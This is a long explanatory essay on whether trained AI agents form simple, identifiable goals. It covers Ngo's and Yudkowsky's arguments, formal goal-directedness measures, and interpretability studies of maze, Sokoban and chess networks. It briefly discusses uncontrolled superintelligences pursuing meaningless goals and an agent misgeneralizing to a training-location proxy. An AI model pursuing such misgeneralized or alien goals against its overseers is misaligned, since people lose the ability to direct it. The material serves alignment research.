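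Ngo compares this with what he calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as approximations to, or special cases of, a simpler value. Utilitarians, for example, see honesty and kindness this way. Some utilitarians count many things as part of welfare, others only the satisfaction of preferences, and hedonists only pleasure. Each of these theories is simpler than the one before and leaves out more of what people ordinarily value.

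### Why the goals might stay complicated

Ngo raises several objections himself, the first being that it takes time to work out specific facts from a compressed theory. Physicists could in principle derive all of chemistry from the Standard Model, their theory of fundamental particles, but this would take far too long for most questions about chemistry. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution can explain many facts about the animals in her park, but she still remembers those facts because she needs them immediately when she meets an animal. Her knowledge becomes better organised but takes up more space, since she now stores the theory as well.

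He therefore replaces "compressed" with "systematic". An agent's representations are systematic if they form a hierarchy in which the agent could rederive the lower ones from simple ones at the top. He says nobody can yet rigorously justify the claim that intelligence favours systematic representations. The revised premise also supports a weaker conclusion about goals. An agent could have a simple goal at the top of its hierarchy and still store thousands of subgoals and rules of thumb that guide most of its actions.

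Goals may also simplify less than beliefs do, because beliefs have to fit the world while an agent can want almost anything. Ngo answers that the boundary between goals and beliefs is blurred, since having a subgoal is much like believing that achieving it would serve some larger goal. He adds that an agent with many goals needs a way to settle conflicts between them and handle unusual cases, and that deciding each case arbitrarily would make its concepts ever more complicated.

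This is a good reason to look for principles, but not necessarily the simplest ones. A cleaning robot might have to decide whether fallen leaves, lost gloves and works of art made from old tins are rubbish. "Whatever people no longer want" would settle most of these cases, but it is much less simple than a goal like maximizing squiggles, since it depends on the concept of what people want. In *Value systematization*, Ngo observes that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and says that AIs may systematize their values much less than people do.

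The savings from a simpler goal may also be tiny. An agent that has to deal with people will probably have a concept of honesty in its world model, whether or not honesty is one of its goals, so making honesty a goal only requires pointing to that concept. Carlsmith roughly assumes that representing or pointing to such a concept takes at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. A simpler goal could then save no more than 0.0001 per cent of the model. Ten extra steps of reasoning in a network limited to 10,000 steps would use 0.1 per cent of its computation, a thousand times as large a share. He calls this calculation initial and hazy, and thinks other influences on training could swamp either effect. If the figures are even roughly right, the space saved would put little pressure on training to replace a human concept with a squiggle.

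One of Ngo's readers pointed out that intelligent agents also represent more things. A mathematician may understand calculus more compactly than a student, but she also understands subjects the student has never heard of. Goals seem to follow the same pattern, since a dog's goals appear more complex than a single-celled organism's, and a person's more complex than a dog's. An agent's full set of goals might therefore grow more complex with intelligence even if each goal becomes simpler.

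### The even numbers and the edge of the Earth

Another reader objected that "simpler" has no fixed meaning without a specified ontology, the set of concepts an agent uses to represent the world and its goals. Suppose an AI can choose a whole number from 1 to 10, and its goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. If it becomes more intelligent and acquires the concept of evenness, it can restate its goal as "choose an even number". The new statement is shorter, but the AI accepts the same numbers as before. The reader concluded that Ngo's argument shows why representations of goals should shrink, but not why the goals themselves should become more like squiggles.

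The saving is clearer with larger numbers. A list that marks each number from 1 to 1,000 as acceptable or not takes 1,000 bits. If the agent's world model already contains about a thousand concepts, picking out "even" takes about ten bits. The goal is shorter because it can now be stated using concepts the agent has learned.

Ngo replied that some goals don't survive such a change intact. Someone who believes the Earth is flat might want to reach its edge. This goal is very hard to express in a modern ontology, because it requires imagining a world in which the known laws of physics are wrong and the photographs from space are fake. Ngo expects the person to adopt a nearby goal that is simple in the new ontology, such as going into space or reaching one of the poles. He thinks the same happens, less dramatically, to concepts that turn out untidy. Air once seemed to be a basic substance, but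 it is a mixture of gases, so anyone with a goal about air now has to specify which mixtures count.

The reader accepted that several old goals could turn into the same new one, but still expected the translation to preserve nearly all of what the agent had wanted. A richer ontology also allows finer distinctions, so it makes new complicated goals possible as well as new simple ones. Ngo agreed that the disagreement was real, and they did not resolve it.

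Their examples concern different situations. An agent can shorten its statement of a goal and keep the same goal if the old concept still makes sense. If the concept breaks down, the agent has to choose a replacement, and a preference for simplicity could affect that choice. Even in the even-numbers example, however, an AI that later has to choose from the numbers 1 to 20 could pick 12 under "choose an even number" but not under the original list. Compression can therefore change what an agent pursues in new situations without making its goal meaningless to people.

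Yudkowsky, whose ideas Ngo was trying to reconstruct, commented that his worry did not depend on AIs having simple goals. He thought an AI that filled the universe with giant mechanical clocks would be just as bad as one that filled it with squiggles. He expected small objects because, if every object scores one point, making them smaller leaves room for more. He guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, but said this could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

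He also wrote that he would not be shocked if AIs' goals turned out to be far more complicated than people's. Gradient descent might produce preferences much faster than evolution and human learning do, and many of them might survive the AI's reflection on its own values, though he thought their survival much less likely than their rapid formation. Alternatively, the AI's first attempt at such reflection might introduce a lot of arbitrary detail that then became permanent.

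## Whether the simplest explanation of behaviour reveals the goal

An observer who could infer an agent's goal from its behaviour would not have to settle whether training produces a separate goal, a collection of heuristics or something in between. But many goals would fit the agent's behaviour even if she knew its whole policy, which is the best behavioural evidence possible. She might therefore apply Occam's razor and choose the goal that explains the policy most briefly.

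### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Taking the intentional stance means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) compares beliefs and desires to patterns in pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows evenly spaced black bars with a few stray dots, "ten black, ten white and so on, except for these dots" is a much shorter description. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description.

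Dennett's example of a system with a goal is a chess-playing computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. The computer would occupy about 10^13 cells. An observer who knew only the rule could predict everything, but she would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to forecast one chess move. If she realised that the cells were playing chess, she could instead ask which move was best. This would take far less work, but her forecasts would sometimes be wrong. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually rules out only 90 per cent of the legal moves.

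By this standard, an observer is justified in ascribing a goal to an agent when doing so shortens the description she needs to predict its behaviour. How much shorter the description gets depends on what she already knows. If she can see the walls of the ten-by-ten maze and knows how to solve mazes, she needs only 7 bits to specify the target, instead of the 200-bit table of arrows.

Dennett does not require the goal to exist as a part of the agent. Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs and desires are real only if the brain contains matching structures. Dennett replies that good design can produce orderly behaviour without an explicit rule. A bird's wing is shaped in accordance with the principles of aerodynamics but contains no statement of them. On Dennett's view, then, the agent with memorised arrows has the goal of reaching row seven, column three just as much as the factored agent.

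Dennett's standard doesn't guarantee a single answer either. He imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for saying only one of them is right. Similarly, it could be useful to describe a chess program either as wanting to win or with a longer account that includes its weaknesses.

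Dennett extends the intentional stance even to thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. "The heating comes on when the room is cold" already covers everything a thermostat does, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing. But when a traveller phones for a taxi, then runs for a train, then borrows a bicycle, only her goal of catching a flight connects these actions.

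### Five explanations of one maze agent

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the shortest explanation can be useless. In their setup, an observer knows the environment and the complete policy, π, so watching can teach her nothing more. She wants to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. The planner may have biases, as people do, and the observer doesn't know what they are.

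Without further restrictions, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward function it is given and always returns that policy. Someone who wanted to help the agent would then have no guidance. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which she falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall anyone could produce.

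The natural remedy is to prefer short pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann construct three short pairs that reveal nothing:

- **(p_π, 0)** has an indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the goal, and a reward of zero for everything.
- **(p_g, R_π)** has a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the now familiar reward of 1 for following π and 0 for anything else.
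- **(−p_g, −R_π)** has a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives −1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged for any pair. If −p is the planner that reverses a reward function's sign before applying p, then (−p)(−R) = p(R). The table applies all this to a maze agent that heads for row seven, column three. It uses the uncompressed lengths worked out earlier, first for an agent in one fixed maze and then for an agent that sees the walls and must cope with any layout.

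| Explanation | What the agent wants | How it chooses | One maze (bits) | Any layout (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To reach row 7, column 3 | Counts back from the best cell | 1,187 | 1,007 |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows its policy regardless | Just over 200 | Just over 1,007 |
| Greedy | To make each move its policy prescribes | Makes the most rewarding move | Just over 200 | Just over 1,007 |
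| Greedy, negated | Not to make those moves | Makes the least rewarding move | Just over 200 | Just over 1,007 |
| Ordinary, negated | To stay away from row 7, column 3 | Counts back from the worst cell | About 1,187 | About 1,007 |

In the fixed maze, the ordinary explanation is almost a thousand bits longer than the three useless ones. An observer who chose the shortest explanation would fail to identify the target even if the agent stored its coordinates.

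The general proof starts with the shortest pair compatible with π. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three useless pairs. Each useless pair is therefore longer than the shortest pair by at most the constant length of those extra lines. The proof assumes a programming language that can express such simple steps briefly, but nothing about the agent.

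Reversing the signs of a pair also takes very little code, so a sensible explanation and its negation are almost the same length. The choice between them matters because a robot that accepted the negation would believe that a person hated everything she pursued and was very bad at avoiding it. It would then try to help her by doing the opposite of what she wanted.

Even a small difference in length can greatly change how likely an explanation is. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a pair that is ten bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic operation is to find the lowest value, the "worst cell" version would be shorter, and behaviour gives no reason to prefer either language.

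### Why the sensible explanation of a person may be long

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the useless pairs are close to the shortest possible and that reversing both signs changes the length very little. They also give three arguments for their conjecture that a reasonable explanation of human behaviour, one that fits people's judgements about when they are being irrational, is not close to the shortest.

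People's biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete explanation of a person's behaviour would have to give the strength of every such bias in every situation. But her policy already contains the effects of her biases, so this argument alone doesn't show that the explanation has to be longer than the policy.

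Even someone who knew an agent's entire policy would have to decide which parts of it were mistakes, and people disagree about this. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A reasonable explanation of behaviour therefore includes information about whoever is judging it, which the policy does not supply.

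Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate a person's values from her mistakes. They present this as a sign that the problem is hard, but acknowledge that it is not a proof.

This conjecture may not apply to artificial agents. The ordinary explanation of the maze agent that can handle any layout takes 1,007 bits, close to the fewest in the table. If an agent plans perfectly for a short goal, its true explanation can be among the shortest. Even then, simplicity alone doesn't identify the true goal, because the useless explanations are about as short.

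An appendix to their paper considers whether a different measure of simplicity would help. Penalising running time doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, because it never uses its reward function and takes no longer than the policy. Limiting only the length of the goal doesn't rule it out either, since its goal is zero. Limiting only the length of the planner still allows the greedy planner, which takes a line or two of code.

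Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the goal should have similar lengths. This requirement would exclude the three standard pairs but not mixtures of them. In the maze, the agent could follow its arrows regardless of reward in the top five rows and greedily collect rewards for following them in the bottom five. The planner and the goal would then each contain half the policy.

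### Assumptions that can favour the ordinary goal

Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids the problem by assuming a planner. Early methods assumed that the agent acted optimally or nearly so. Many later methods assume that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value, so it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Either assumption rules out the indifferent planner and the planners that seek low rewards. Several goals may still fit the behaviour, but experiments in other environments can narrow them down.

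A wrong assumption about the planner leads to wrong conclusions about the goal. If a man always forgets to buy milk, an observer who assumes that he plans well will conclude that he prefers to go without. More observations won't correct this, because he will keep forgetting.

A weaker assumption is that a single planner serves many goals. If an observer sees the maze agent head for ten different targets and assumes that one planner produced all ten policies, this rules out the indifferent planner, which returns the same policy for every goal. The greedy planner can still produce all ten policies, but each of its ten reward functions has to contain a full set of arrows. If each goal needs a separate description, the ordinary explanation is about 750 bits shorter, just as one planner takes less space than ten policy tables.

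That advantage disappears if one program can describe all ten reward functions together. The program can include the backward count and use it to work out each set of arrows, so the description of the goals now contains the real planner. To favour the ordinary explanation, the observer has to count the length of each goal's description separately.

Even then, the negated explanation is as short as the ordinary one, because the same sign change works for every target. Other changes also work. Suppose the agent wants to reach row four, column three, but its planner swaps north and south in its goal before working out a route. The agent will go to row seven, column three, and the same swap would account for any other target. The observer can learn that a few bits control where the agent goes, but she needs a further assumption to decide what those bits mean. She could assume that the planner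 usually helps to achieve its goal, which rules out the negated planner and makes the one that swaps north and south unlikely.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these "normative", because they concern what counts as acting reasonably and cannot come from observation alone. They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want.

### Scoring behaviour for goal-directedness

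Several researchers have built such assumptions into formal measures of how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018) compare two types of explanation. A "device" responds to its inputs according to a fixed rule, while an "agent" acts to maximise a utility function, with occasional mistakes. If both types are equally likely at the start, then

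P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the agent explanations give to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device explanations. More plausible explanations can count for more in these averages.

They tested this in a small grid with four coloured balloons. The possible agents each wanted to reach one balloon, and the possible devices reacted only to their last move and whatever was in front of them. A system that went straight to the magenta balloon was about 950 times more likely to be an agent than a device. One that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still nearly 100,000 times more likely to be an agent. A system that ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall looked like a device.

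These odds depend on Orseau and colleagues' choice of four simple goals and a limited set of devices. They point out that if the devices include every possible program and are penalised only for length, any agent is also a device, with a description longer by only a constant. If devices are also penalised for running time but agents are not penalised for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by counting each bit of the utility function twice.

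A high score is not evidence of a stored goal or a search. Orseau and colleagues mention the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. This network plays well without looking ahead, yet "It wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its parameters. The agent with memorised arrows would get the same score as the factored agent.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's definition comes closest to the original claim that goals are simpler than policies. She gives a policy π a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs about the world ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

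C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

C measures complexity, including program length and the logarithms of running time and memory. D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures roughly how complex the beliefs are. A high g means that any policy that matches this one's performance must be much more complex than the goal and the beliefs together.

In the fixed ten-by-ten maze, the 200-bit table of arrows does as well as any policy, so if only length counts, g for reaching the target is at most about 200 − 180 − 7 = 13 bits. If the agent has to cope with any layout, its beliefs need to include only a short rule for how the walls may vary. Then g could approach 1,000 bits if no program much shorter than 1,007 bits does as well.

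Under Kosoy's definition, the reward that gives 1 for each move the policy prescribes has a g close to zero, because it is about as complex as the policy. A negated goal also fails, because even the simplest policy does at least as well at −U as an agent that is as bad as possible at achieving it. The definition rules out the negation by counting only success at a goal, so it assumes that a goal-directed agent is competent.

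Kosoy also conjectured that any two goals that give an agent a high enough score would recommend almost equally good behaviour. This would limit how far Armstrong and Mindermann's pessimism applies to intelligent agents. She later said that her formal version was probably false, though a different version might hold.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a policy by how accurately a goal predicts its actions. For a given utility function U, they consider every level of success an agent could have. At each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does. The score is then

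MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(a | s) − log(1/|A|) ) ],

where π′ ranges over those most random policies, the sum covers all the agent's decisions, and |A| is the number of available actions. A score of zero means that the goal predicts the actions no better than chance.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it does so 80 per cent of the time, the average log probability of its choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guesses, so it scores 0.19. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that users could give such a mouse a negative score, but this again assumes in advance that agents succeed at their goals.

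If the goal U can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer choose which variables U may depend on, for example the mouse's position but not its moves. If the observer leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

The goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour can be the wrong one. MacDermott and colleagues trained optimal policies in a grid with a cliff, using goal regions of different sizes. As the region grew, the true goal's score fell, because more policies could reach the region and success was weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it. But when the researchers searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest part of the region, so a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted their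 movements better than the true goal did.

They also proved that a final goal cannot score higher than a step that completely determines whether the agent achieves it. Suppose being at the gate by noon determines whether a traveller catches her flight. Being at the gate by noon will then score at least as high as catching the flight, even if she cares only about the flight.

### Working out a world model from a policy

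An observer who already knows an agent's goals can use its policy to learn something else. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that receive a goal as an instruction and act on it. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P in its environment, with an error of at most

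√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent choices and see which it takes. Suppose a maze has a slippery cell, and an experimenter wants to know how often the agent expects to slip there. She can ask it to choose between slipping at most k times in 100 attempts and slipping more than k times. If its choice switches when k is about 30, its policy implies a slipping probability of about 30 per cent.

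If an event has a probability of one half, and an agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, the probability estimated from its behaviour is off by at most 0.1. For goals of up to 5,001 steps, the maximum error is 0.01. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But the behaviour of an agent that is perfect only at controlling the next step may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

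The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment with fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, which matters because few real systems see everything relevant to their decisions.

Richens and colleagues infer a world model from a policy and a set of goals, and they contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a world model. They avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the experimenter supplies the goals and the agent is assumed to be competent. An agent whose planner reversed the sign of every goal would fail most of its tasks, so the theorem would not apply to it.

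The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores its world model, or its goal, as a separate part. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would also meet its conditions.

An observer can't tell from an agent's policy alone how the agent produces its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

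These goals are exact opposites in this hand, and her call fits both. We could tell them apart by looking at her algorithm. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below one half, she wants him to win. But this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and brains and trained networks don't come with such labels.

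## What has been found inside game-playing networks

Researchers can work out what some of the numbers inside a trained network represent. They look for numbers that change with something in a game, such as the position of a target, then overwrite those numbers while the network is running and check whether its behaviour changes as expected. Overwriting is the stronger test, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its behaviour.

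Researchers have looked inside networks that play a maze game, Sokoban and chess. No programmer put a goal or a planner into these networks as a separate part. For each network, we can ask whether it plans, whether it stores its goal separately from its planning, and whether an engineer could replace that goal, and with how wide a range of others. The answers can differ. For example, a thermostat has a replaceable target but no planner, and a chess program may plan without having a separate goal to replace.

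### Moving the cheese in a maze

Langosco and colleagues trained a video-game agent that kept going to the right even after they moved its coin. They also trained a network to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

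*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines what determines whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner. It uses about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at some square. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 per cent of them, while a simple statistical model using three distances in the maze was right in 82.4 per cent. One of those distances, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps. If the network were planning a walk to the cheese, the number of steps should matter, because walls can make nearby cheese a long way off. It seems instead that nearby cheese triggers the pursuit of cheese, much as rubbish in view triggered the imaginary cleaning robot.

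The network has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through it are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, which are numbers the network recomputes at every step. In eleven of these channels, the high values appear wherever the cheese is. When Mini and colleagues replaced the contents of all eleven with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11 per cent.

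The researchers then tried to steer the agent by changing a single activation out of 32,768. Setting it to a high value often sent the agent past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well the further the chosen square was from the route to the top-right corner. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct route to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels that track the cheese. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

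Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". "Retargetable" may be too strong, because the edits may have changed the network's information about where the cheese was, and not its goal. Similarly, a taxi driver who is convinced that the airport has moved will drive somewhere else, but he still has the goal of taking you to the airport. Another of their experiments fits this reading. They recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese in the maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. If the vector measured how strongly the agent was drawn to cheese, adding it should have made the attraction stronger, but it made no difference.

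The network stores the position of one target in places that an engineer can find and edit, and she can replace it with some other positions in the maze. Those eleven channels don't fully determine whether the network heads for the cheese or the corner. The experiments were designed to find goals, so they don't show whether the network plans a route before it moves.

Sending the agent to a new square is also a narrow kind of retargeting. A wider kind would change the type of object it looks for. The mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) would suit a test of this. They contain a rewarded object, such as a red cross, and sometimes a second object that earns nothing. Objects come in three colours and four shapes, making twelve possible combinations. An engineer could try to make an agent trained on red crosses look for blue rings instead.

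### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a warehouse keeper has to push boxes onto marked target squares. He can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there for good. A player who doesn't look ahead will often make a level impossible to solve.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that became very good at Sokoban. It has no built-in search or world model, but it has a memory and runs the same layers several times before each move. Guez and colleagues noticed that it solved more levels when given extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was using the time to plan.

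Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside an agent trained to play Sokoban. The agent was a DRC network with three layers, which it ran three times per move. They trained it on 250 million moves, using levels with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. They guessed that the agent might store its plan square by square, recording for each square the direction, if any, from which it will next step onto the square and the direction, if any, in which it will next push a box off it.

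Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. Bush and colleagues read the answers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute weighted sums of activations. Each probe took only the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square, so it needed 160 weights for its five answers. A classifier this small can't solve Sokoban levels by itself. Similar probes given the board instead of the activations did far worse, so the agent must have worked out most of the answers.

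When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues found that these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, a longer route replaced an obvious one that was blocked, or a box's route switched to a different target. When the agent had to stand still for the first five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate over the fifteen extra rounds of computation.

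They then changed the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. At chosen squares, they added a probe's weights for one answer to the activations:

g′ = g + w,

where g is the list of 32 activations for the square and w is the list of weights for the answer they wanted. They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random weights of about the same size. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind.

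| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way, probe weights (%) | Same, random weights (%) | Agent pushes a box the long way, probe weights (%) | Same, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Results varied widely between sets of random weights, but the probe weights were clearly better on average in every layer. The agent was therefore acting on the plan decoded by the probes. Bush and colleagues also saved copies of the agent during the first 50 million moves of training. The copies that benefited from extra time to compute before moving were those whose plans could be decoded well.

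This is good evidence of planning, but the edits changed only the route. In every successful case, the boxes still ended up on the targets.

### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another DRC network, trained for two billion moves, and worked out much of its method from its parameters. They could read its plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of routes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means a box there will go right.

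Erasing what the network's 59 route channels remembered from the previous move lowered its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The smaller number of channels does not fully explain the difference, since erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered the success rate by 41.3 per cent. Editing the channels that hold the boxes' routes changed the agent's next move to the intended one in 86.3 per cent of attempts.

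To plan, the network uses small filters that respond to the picture of the board and mark the first squares of possible routes, leading away from each box and towards each target. Other filters extend every route by one square at a time, more strongly straight ahead than round a corner. Walls produce negative values, which these same filters pass back along any route that has hit a wall. This weakens the route until a different one can grow from an earlier square. When two routes for a box compete, they suppress each other and the stronger one survives.

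In one large level, a route growing backwards from the target went up, turned right and ran into a wall. Negative value at the wall then spread back to the junction, and the route grew in another direction and reached the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the value at the wall positive, the network drew a route through the wall. The filters behind this behaviour encode which square each move leads to and what blocks it, so they make up part of a world model.

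Four more networks, trained from different random parameters, developed similar channels and filters. In the main network, the competition between routes was present after 19 million moves, less than one per cent of its training.

The method also works on boards much larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training. The original network failed on zig-zag levels larger than 15 by 15 because the values along a route faded with distance. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant parameters by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25. If the network had only memorised answers to small boards, strengthening them would not have had this effect.

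### Where the Sokoban agent keeps its goal

Taufeeque and colleagues present their network as a mesa-optimizer, a term from Hubinger and colleagues. The evidence that it performs a search is strong, but it is less clear that it explicitly represents its objective, which a mesa-optimizer must do by definition.

Eight of the network's channels mainly mark the positions of the targets, though some also mark boxes or the agent. When the targets are on different squares, the same filters plan routes to those squares. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied could even form plans for levels with extra boxes and targets. Wentworth expected this kind of planner, in which one procedure handles every pairing of a box with a target.

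A user can therefore give the agent any new goal of the form "put the boxes on these squares". For example, the user could have the boxes lined up along a wall by marking the squares there as targets. Marking targets can't tell the agent to keep boxes off them, however, or to finish in the top-left corner itself. Those goals would require changing the planner, because the rule that boxes belong on targets is built into the filters that start routes at targets, and the network has no separate entry for that rule that the user could overwrite.

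The agent's preference for short routes is even harder to separate from its planning. The agent usually takes the shortest route, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no penalty for length in the route channels. It normally takes short routes because routes grow one square at a time, so the two ends of a short one meet sooner. An observer might reasonably include "use as few moves as possible" in the agent's goal, given this behavior and the 0.1 points deducted for every move in training.

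In one test, researchers planted two unfinished routes in the network's memory. When complete, one would be 13 squares long and the other 7, but each lacked only its last two squares. The agent took the longer route. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the agent took the shorter one. The agent's preference about the number of moves is a side effect of how its planner works, so an engineer who wanted to remove it would find no number to set to zero.

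The values in the route channels record the plan, and their strength also determines which plan the network follows. In a factored agent, the planner would produce the plans and the goal would score them. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the route values to a value function with odd biases. For example, when two routes are equally good, the network favours one that starts downwards over one that starts to the right.

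Their account is also incomplete. They could not interpret 21 of the channels or explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### Looking ahead in chess and then playing something else

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela Chess Zero's network looks ahead when it chooses a move in a single pass, without its usual search program. The network they studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

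"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela Chess Zero on 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't, chosen so that simple rules of thumb would probably not be enough. In one, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about the square the rook will move to should affect its decision to move the knight.

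To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activations for one square into the run on the real position. Copying them in layer 10 for the square of the player's second move, the rook's square in this example, reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average factor of about 6.5, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Even the most sensitive of the squares with no special role in the puzzle had a much smaller effect. They also traced one path that carries information from the second move's square to the first move's square. A probe predicted the second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random parameters.

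Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. In a set of 609 puzzles with an alternative line, interfering with the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other. He also found faint signs that the network looks ahead to the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The results depended heavily on the type of position. A component that mattered a great deal when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved was much less important in other puzzles.

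Even when the look-ahead finds the best move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final output stage to each earlier layer to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer produced the right move but the full network played a different one. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

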